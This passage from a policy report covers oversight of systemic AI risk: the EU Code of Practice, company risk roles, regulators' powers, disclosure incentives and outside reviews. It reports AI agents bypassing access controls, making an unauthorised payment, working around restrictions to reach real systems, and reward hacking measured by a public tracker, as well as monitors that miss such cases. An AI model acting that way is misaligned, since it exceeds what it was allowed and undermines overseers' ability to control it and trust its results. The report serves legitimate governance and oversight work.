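6. Monitor the model after release. The company collects feedback and incident reports, gives independent evaluators access, and generally updates the report on its most capable models every six months.

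The developer chooses both the tiers and the margin, and these choices can decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Suppose the upper tier for cyberattacks starts at 50 successes in 100 practice attacks, and a new model succeeds in 44. With a margin of 8 points for abilities that the tests may have missed, the model counts as 52 and needs stronger safeguards, but with a margin of 5 it counts as 49 and doesn't. An outside body should therefore ask for the score, the boundary and the margin, because the developer's conclusion that the risk is "acceptable" reveals little without them.

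Multi-stakeholder bodies need to ask developers separately about models used only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. The document also uses "systemic" to cover both systemic risks under the AI Act and catastrophic risks under California's law.

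The public sees less than the AI Office does because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details.

### Four responsibilities inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code covers who manages systemic risk inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets this commitment and gives companies a checklist. It focuses on the division of responsibilities because the Commission thought this part most needed clarifying. The table lists the four responsibilities and who the Code suggests should hold each one.

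| Responsibility | The job | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A risk or audit committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners assess risks and check how they manage them | A chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products |
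| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | Internal auditors, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Suppose the head of research wants to release a model on Monday, but the cyberattack tests will take another week. The head of research is responsible for the risk but also benefits from an early release. The chief risk officer has no product to launch and can take the disagreement to the board's committee. An auditor can later check whether the tests finished before the release. In a company without these separate roles, the head of research might decide alone, without review.

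The Code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy "risk culture". It suggests signs of such a culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and a ban on retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities.

Companies can write all this into a document without changing how they make decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets out criteria for scoring companies' frameworks. Several are close to Commitment 8, such as having an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee. But these criteria concern what a framework includes. To find out whether the roles work, a body could ask how often the risk officer objected to a release in the past year and what happened next. If the officer objected to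 none of 20 releases, they may have had no reason to object or no influence, so the body should also ask to see some of their assessments.

### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers were not on the list. The number of signatures is not very informative, because the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

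Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta still has to comply with the Act (Euronews, 2025). Signing the Code doesn't guarantee compliance. Schwab and colleagues note that companies may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Act's legal presumption of conformity applies only to those that follow official European standards.

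In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the agreement lacked means of enforcement.

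A body can cite these promises when it asks for information, since a company that has publicly agreed to share alerts will find it harder to refuse. If a developer has signed nothing, the body may have to rely on the organisations that use its models for information.

### What companies have published about their agents

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving. Most happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case that OpenAI rated "critical", an internal model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another model grading the work marked some of the resulting answers as correct. If such grades are used in training, a model can learn to do the same thing again.

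On 26 June, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September, at least 67 days later. The company had the records all along, but nobody had noticed the payment in them. The Code's reporting deadlines would not have helped, because they start only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning.

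Outsiders discovered some of the incidents before OpenAI disclosed them. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that its agents had made to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the edits because they were similar to cases it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported further cases. OpenAI then published six incidents in September, its first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

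OpenAI's explanation makes some sense if the purpose of disclosure is to describe new kinds of behaviour. But a body looking for systemic risk also needs to know how often a known behaviour happens, so it should collect similar cases too.

The wiki case also exposed a weakness in the Code. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit any of the Code's categories of serious incident. The AI Office might still hear of such a case, because a near miss can oblige a company to update its model report, but only if the company has reason to think the near miss seriously undermines its earlier argument that the risks were acceptable.

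Anthropic has had similar problems. In July 2026 it disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 records, and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

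Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, described further actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that searched the transcripts of recent internal tests. They found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own test environment to reach outside systems without permission, although some models made use of faulty settings.

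A search like this is less reassuring the more its monitors miss. Suppose a monitor clears one million transcripts, and staff then read a random 2,000 of them. If they find one serious case, the monitor has probably missed about 500. If they find none, it could still have missed as many as 1,500, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. Companies should therefore publish the number of transcripts that people checked as well as the number that software scanned.

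### Usage data

Some companies also publish data on what people use their models for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI staff and outside economists, reports about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025. At that volume, a fault in one message per million would occur about 18,000 times a week.

The study covered only consumer accounts, so it can't show how many hospitals or banks depended on OpenAI's models. Companies usually publish totals by topic or country, but mapping dependency requires totals by sector and model version. A developer can produce these for its direct customers but may need software vendors to supply the rest.

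### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, runs a channel through which large developers warn one another. Under a March 2025 agreement, its members share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants.

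For example, if one company finds a prompt that gets its model to ignore its safeguards, the others can test their own models before the trick spreads. The companies may use what they learn only for safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, evaluations or incident response plans. This restriction makes it easier for a company to tell its competitors about a weakness.

The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief doesn't give examples or say how many warnings members exchanged. Biased hiring software and hospitals' dependence on one model mostly fall outside the three categories. The Forum hopes to include more companies and is exploring ways to share with governments. Without seeing the warnings' contents, a multi-stakeholder body could ask the Forum for a yearly count of warnings by category and the number that led another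 member to change something.

### Why companies hold back

The Forum says that fear of regulatory penalties, lost competitive advantage, and legal liability discourages sharing. Legal trouble is a realistic worry. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, fifteen American states demanded that evidence be preserved, and California's attorney general was investigating, according to The Next Web.

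Competition and reputation make this worse. A company that publishes 19 incidents can look more dangerous than one that publishes none, even if the second company never looked for any. Details of an incident may also reveal an unreleased model's abilities to rivals.

Suppose a developer finds a weakness that other companies' models probably share. Disclosing it would save the developer €1 million and others €20 million, but cost the developer €5 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Society would gain €16 million overall, but the developer would lose €4 million, so it has a reason to keep quiet. If a protected channel reduced the €5 million cost to €500,000, the developer would gain from disclosing.

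A safe harbour, like the one American pilots have, is a legal promise not to punish people for what they report, usually on certain conditions. The Code takes a small step towards one by recognising that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A stronger safe harbour could protect AI companies from regulatory fines on terms similar to the pilots'. It should leave victims' right to compensation intact, since a company could otherwise escape responsibility by reporting its own misconduct.

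Confidential channels are easier to set up. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two cases that companies shared anonymously during an assessment in early 2026. METR warns that it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report. Employees may need their own channel. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the AI Office to set up an optionally anonymous one for whistleblowers.

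Standard formats reduce the work of answering and make it easier to notice what a company has left out. At least 20 developers have published reports under the G7's Hiroshima framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These reports describe how companies manage risk, so a body would still need figures on use and near misses. It can borrow wording from *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of risks and safeguards placed in the public domain so that others could copy it into standards.

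### The developers' case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some things private. Publishing the exact words that defeat a safeguard would help attackers, and conversations with a chatbot can contain medical or financial secrets. The Forum also argues that very broad reporting rules would bury serious warnings under trivial ones, and that short deadlines can lead to unreliable reports, written before engineers have found the cause.

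It recommends that companies report near misses mainly through voluntary channels, and it warns that they will share less if taking part in a forum triggers a duty to report to a regulator. This is reasonable for minor problems, but the duty to report serious incidents should depend on what happened, regardless of whether the company has also told its competitors.

The case for secrecy is much stronger for technical details than for basic facts. An attacker learns almost nothing from the number of near misses in a quarter, or from the dates when a company discovered them. Even technical findings rarely need to stay secret forever. The Code generally lets a company stop independent evaluators from publishing their findings for no more than 30 business days. A body could propose a similar limit for companies' own findings, with extensions for unfixed weaknesses.

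### A model information request

The request below is written for a body that monitors hospitals, but most of it would work for other sectors. It covers the past 12 months and leaves out model weights, attack instructions and users' conversations, which the body doesn't need and might not be able to protect.

| Question for the developer | Form of answer | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model versions were available, and when did each one change? | List with dates, including changes that customers were not told about | Everyone |
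| How many healthcare customers use each version, directly or through software vendors? | Ranges, such as 100 to 500, by country | The body, which publishes totals |
| Which vendors supply the model to emergency departments? | Names | The body only |
| How many accounts did you suspend for misuse, and how much use did your monitors check? | Counts by type of misuse | Everyone |
| Do you use a more capable model internally than the one you sell? | Yes or no, with its main uses and what systems it can access | The body; a summary for the public |
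| What incidents and near misses did you find? | For each: dates it happened, you found it and you reported it; version; type of fault; whether other versions share it | The body; counts and delays for the public |
| How many agent transcripts did software scan, and how many of those it cleared did people read? | Two counts, with the number of problems that people found | Everyone |
| How close is the model to your next risk tier? | Test score, tier boundary and safety margin | The body; the tier for the public |
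| Who holds each of the four responsibilities, and how often did the risk officer object to a release? | Job titles, number of objections and their outcomes | Everyone |
| What can't you see? | For example, use through resellers or copies that customers run themselves | Everyone |

The body should send every developer the same questions on the same day and allow perhaps 30 business days for replies. Each answer should be labelled "public", "confidential", "withheld" or "unknown". A company that withholds information should give a reason and a date on which it will reconsider. The body should publish who replied and which questions they answered.

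It should publish a combined total only when at least three companies have contributed. With two, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

Before sending the request widely, the body should test it with one or two developers and ask their engineers how long each answer took. It should drop a question that takes three weeks to answer if the answer wouldn't change what the body does. It should also ask a few hospitals which models they use and when their tools last changed. If a hospital names a version that the developer says it withdrew in March, either someone's records are wrong or the hospital is still using the old model to sort patients.

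## Using the powers of regulators

Regulators can require a developer to disclose information that it could refuse to give a monitoring body, such as which hospitals use its model. They can also test the model, order changes and impose fines. The EU has the most complete system of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to use these powers on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

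### What the AI Office can do

Developers had to follow the rules for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. During that year, its staff held "technical compliance dialogues" with companies about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission still calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and keeps the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

Suppose the developer of Model M, which the AI Act classes as having systemic risk, releases an update that makes triage tools worse at spotting heart attacks, and the AI Office suspects that the developer did not assess the update properly.

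| Power | How the AI Office could use it |
|---|---|
| Request information | Ask for the date of every change to the model, with test results from before and after |
| Evaluate the model | Test both versions itself, or appoint independent experts to do so |
| Order measures | Require the developer to reduce the risk, for example by restoring the old version |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall | Limit the model's availability in the EU or take it off the market |
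| Fine | Penalise the developer for breaking the rules or for giving false answers |

Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model only to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the documents have not settled the matter. A complaint that Model M is bad at cardiology would not be enough to justify an evaluation.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company must provide and by when, and must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that wrongly tells the AI Office that nothing changed in March therefore risks a fine, whereas giving a voluntary body the same answer risks embarrassment. Refusing to answer is also punishable, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported.

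The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If delaying a release would cost that company €900 million in sales, even the largest fine might not persuade it to wait, but an order to withdraw the model could.

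### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 developers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, and developers whose models carry systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

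OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their agents' break-ins at outside organisations that summer. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked them for more. It also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

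It is unclear how far the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of models that escape during testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Article 2(8) does exclude testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The AI Office could argue that an agent that has escaped onto other people's websites is being tested in those conditions. The companies could reply that "testing in real-world conditions" in the Act means planned trials of a product, not accidents.

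The AI Office's second argument is probably stronger. Both companies already sell advanced models in the EU, so they must assess those models' risks and keep them secure. What happened in their tests is evidence of how well they do that.

### How the Scientific Panel raises an alert

The European Commission appointed the EU Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's 60 members, most of them academics, serve for two years. They may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This rule leaves room for judgement about people whose organisations depend on developers for access to models.

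The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that the model meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The first ground doesn't mention the most advanced models, so the panel could arguably use it for an older model that many employers rely on. But the article also requires an alert to include a contact at the developer of the model "with systemic risk", which suggests a narrower reading.

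The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Members prepare an alert, which they can do on their own initiative. It has to describe the facts and give reasons.
2. At least a simple majority of all members must support it, which means 31 of the 60.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when that arrives.
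4. The AI Office either closes the alert or uses its powers, after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states.
5. If it acts, the panel's secretariat appoints three members to advise on the measures.

Because a majority of all members must agree, an absence can have the same effect as a vote against. If only 40 members take part, 31 of them, or 78 percent, have to agree. The panel could avoid this with a silence procedure, in which members who don't object count as agreeing.

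After an alert, the AI Office must make a decision but does not have to act. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert. An outside body that supplied the evidence might never learn why the Office did not act.

The panel has already influenced enforcement in a less formal way. After a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, it contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case of a model escaping containment, say whether each one had affected the EU, and explain how they had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices. Asking for every case was sensible because OpenAI had chosen not to publish some of its own.

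### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded evaluation, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. This can include logs of the company's internal tests, which an evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model won't see.

On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to propose how this should work, ahead of an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should qualify as an evaluator, whether evaluators should see training data and models used only internally, and how long they should stay. It also asks when a company may delay or redact the evaluators' findings, and whether reports should say if redactions affect the conclusions.

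Evaluators who spend a year among a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. The call suggests rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. After each rotation, though, the new evaluator might need months to learn where the company keeps its incident records.

### When a model runs inside a large platform

A search engine with a built-in chatbot can fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The presumption described earlier, that managing risks under the Digital Services Act also satisfies the AI Act, comes from the AI Act's Recital 118. It spares companies duplicate risk assessments, which some legal scholars worry would hold back innovation.

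Critics see a gap in how risks are assessed when a platform uses an AI model. Suppose a chatbot wrongly answers one in 1,000 questions about voting, and a search engine shows its answers above the results of 50 million such searches. People would see about 50,000 wrong answers. Estimating that total requires both the error rate, which the developer knows, and the number of searches, which the search engine knows. Hacker and colleagues therefore argue that Microsoft's assessment of Bing's chatbot should cover how its use in search affects what people find, as well as the safety of the model.

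Recital 118 makes an exception for significant risks that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. However, the exception applies only once somebody has identified such a risk, and the presumption gives the company less reason to look for one.

Even the division of work inside the European Commission has been confusing. Hacker and colleagues read the Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act as leaving advance investigations of these combined services to the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, but the Commission described its plan as giving the AI Office oversight of AI built into very large platforms and search engines. A body that finds a problem with one of these services should send its evidence to both the AI Office and the Digital Services Act team.

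### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues looked for comparable rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. They counted a rule as a systemic-risk duty if it required a company or public authority to assess risks from general-purpose AI to a system, a sector or society. The risk had to be one that could disrupt a sector or lead to a serious incident as the OECD defines it. For example, a rule that made a health ministry review how many hospitals depend on one model could count, but a rule that made one hospital check its own triage tool would not.

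Dependence on a few suppliers counted only if it could seriously harm the economy, it came from general-purpose AI itself, and the rule required a particular body to keep it under review. This test is broader than the AI Act's definition because it doesn't require the risk to be specific to the most advanced models.

Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026, using AI to help extract the relevant rules. They required a full search and a check by an outside expert before recording that a jurisdiction had no rule. They studied what the rules require, not whether anyone obeys them. They based their categories partly on EU law, which they acknowledge helps explain why the EU's coverage looks the most complete.

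Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one systemic-risk duty. Only Korea, Brazil, the EU and Australia had any such duties in binding law, and only the EU and Korea imposed them on developers across the whole economy. Public authorities bore 46 percent of the duties, all of which applied after a model's release. Cyber risks and fundamental rights each appeared 21 times in the rules, loss of control 11 times and the concentration of power 5 times.

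Fewer than a quarter of the duties required anyone to share the assessment with a named authority. This may be the most important figure in the study for a monitoring body, which can't tell that several companies have found the same fault if each keeps its assessment to itself.

The study also found 136 rules on evaluating models or verifying claims about them. Ninety allowed or required self-assessment, 30 allowed for assessment by an independent third party, and only six were in binding law. The study's summary calls the EU the only jurisdiction with a binding evaluation duty on developers, but its detailed findings also list Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act. Most of the rules that require safety tests do not set a pass mark.

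### Institutes that test without powers

Several governments have created institutes to test advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute examines what models can do, how much they help someone attempt a dangerous task, and how well their safeguards work. It has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, but only the AI Office could act on its results.

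Having no powers may help an institute, because a company may show more to scientists who can't fine it. The British institute has published awkward findings, including its nineteen cases of agents acting without permission. But the institute can do little if a company stops cooperating.

The institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. It lets them compare methods and run joint tests, but it can't give a member powers that its government has withheld.

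Governments can also use their position as customers. Under Japan's 2026 procurement guideline, companies that sell generative AI to the government must meet testing requirements and verify a model again after a major update. A national health service could likewise refuse to buy any triage tool unless its supplier names the underlying model and reports each change to it.

### The United States and China

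The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its announcement, the department told the centre to reach voluntary agreements with developers and to lead evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security. These evaluations would cover a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, but probably not hospitals' dependence on one model.

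A Senate bill introduced on 24 September 2026 would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that rate, a single violation would have to continue for more than six years to cost as much as the €600 million fine in the earlier example.

Under China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Inspectors can also require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms. These are substantial powers to obtain information, but the measures exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a risk that arises in a company's internal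 tests.

### Speed and staff

Critics of the EU's system doubt that the AI Office will use its powers fully or can check what developers tell it. In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter, which Uuk summarises. They urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

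The Commission answers that it is enforcing the Act and has prepared to do so. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

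The complaint that the AI Office is slow is only partly fair. It sent its first requests 22 days after gaining its powers, and starting with dialogue makes sense where a new duty is unclear. There is less reason to start that way when asking for simple facts, such as how many times a model escaped, which a company can give in a week.

The complaint about resources is stronger. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records after its models reached outside systems. At five minutes each, rereading them all would take one person more than seven years. The AI Office has to check samples instead, and how well the threat of a fine deters false answers depends on how often it checks. If it had a 2 percent chance of catching a false answer, the expected cost of a €600 million fine would be only €12 million.

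### Working with a regulator

A body without legal powers can offer a regulator evidence it lacks, such as matching reports from forty hospitals, and ask it to put specific questions to the developer. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The vendor of a triage tool could use the reporting channel to report that Model M changed without warning.

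Multi-stakeholder bodies can also work through the Scientific Panel. If three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside stakeholders, and the participants and conclusions become public. With the support of 20 members, the panel can ask the AI Office to demand information from a developer. A body that wants the panel to issue an alert should present its evidence in the form Article 90 requires, with the facts, the reasons for the alert and a contact at the developer, so that a member can take it up quickly.

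National authorities that supervise AI products can also ask for the panel's help, which may be useful when a medical tool has a fault. The AI Act's Advisory Forum brings together companies, researchers and civil society. It can't compel anyone, but the AI Office briefs it on enforcement, and in November its members discussed AI agents as a possible topic for its advice.

The body should not expect to see the developer's answers, because when the AI Office obtains information at the panel's request, only the members assigned to that task can read it. The body could more realistically ask the regulator to confirm specific points, such as whether Model M changed between 3 and 10 March and whether other versions have the same fault. Hospitals could act on that confirmation without seeing trade secrets.

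Working closely with a regulator can also discourage people from reporting, as the FAA found with pilots, and hospital staff may be reluctant too. Before sharing anything, the body should agree in writing that it will pass on the model, version, dates and type of fault, but will name hospitals or staff only with their consent. It should also tell hospitals and staff that this promise doesn't remove anyone's legal duty to report a death.

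## Independent checks by researchers and civil society

The AI Office can check only a sample of what developers tell it, and much of what it learns stays confidential. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups partly fill this gap by testing models, checking companies' claims, reporting harms that official channels miss, and disputing what counts as a risk.

Suppose the developer of Model M announces that its March update made triage tools safer. A university can test the old and new versions on the same cases. If the developer grants access, an outside evaluator can judge whether the internal evidence supports the announcement. A patients' group can collect accounts of missed heart attacks that no hospital reported, much as volunteer-run databases do for AI incidents in general. A charity for deaf people can argue that the developer measured the wrong thing, because it counted deaths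 but not the patients who gave up on a voice-operated tool.

### A review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic reached this conclusion because it thinks its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its tests. It also thinks its safeguards would probably prevent other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

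Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which includes material that Anthropic left out of the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

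METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance is temporary because the next model will probably be more capable. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

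A clean result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would often produce one too. Suppose a body estimates a 10 percent chance that the risk is high. If the company's checks come out clean 90 percent of the time when the risk is low and 60 percent of the time when it is high, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 7 percent. If they come out clean only 5 percent of the time when the risk is high, a clean result lowers it to about 0.6 percent.

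Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic had begun giving six METR staff desks, company computers and almost the same access as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on what was missing.

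METR used this access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the danger from AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic had told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the internal report, which was again less reassuring, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

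In October, METR saw one document and could publish everything it wrote about that document. In November, it saw much more, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A monitoring body that relies on an evaluator needs to know how much the evaluator saw and how much it could publish.

Outside checks have also changed what companies find and report. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts in July missed some from runs with internet access. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and these included a fourth break-in to a real system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion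 about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" such reports (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could show to be false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. METR's reviews are closer to a second medical opinion than to a financial audit, and another competent team could reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

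### Repeating the same test in public

Running the same test on many models, and repeating it as new ones appear, shows how the models compare and whether they are getting better. A review of one company's report can't show either. Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched a public tracker to make these comparisons on 1 December 2026. It has 17 sets of tests, according to the company's announcement, *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker* (IT Business Net, 2026). The tests cover chemical and biological risks, attacks that hide instructions in outside content, and "reward hacking", in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly.

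In the reward hacking test, which has 25 scenarios, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) showed very large differences:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Google has models near both ends of the range, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves. Small differences in score may come from a single scenario. If every scenario has the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4 percent. That could account for the gap between the top two models, but not for the gap between 8 and 51 percent.

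Evaluators can also miss cheating by AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its test records, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. If a monitor catches 80 percent of cheating, a measured rate of 4 percent means a true rate of 5 percent.

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in its rankings of AI companies. It carries out private evaluations for AI labs, so it may have clients among the companies it ranks, and it developed 12 of the 17 sets of tests with Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers. However, it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control, publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and lets others reuse the results. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that it also draws on more than 23,000 people who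 try to break AI systems, and that its latest contest offers $300,000 in prizes. Their new attacks should help keep the tests up to date.

A body that uses the tracker should rerun a few scenarios itself, save dated copies of the results, and rely on the tracker's figures rather than the publicity. The announcement listed five Anthropic and OpenAI models as having the lowest rates, of up to 9.5 percent, but Gemini 4 Neon's rate in the tracker is lower than that.

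Outside tests can themselves cause harm. In nine of 43 runs of UK AISI's hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, but has since stopped doing so.

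### What makes an evaluator independent

The Code of Practice generally requires developers to bring in qualified independent evaluators, but lets them go without if they search properly and find none. The AI Office therefore has to define "qualified" carefully, because developers can choose friendly evaluators if the standard is too loose and will test alone if it is so strict that nobody qualifies.

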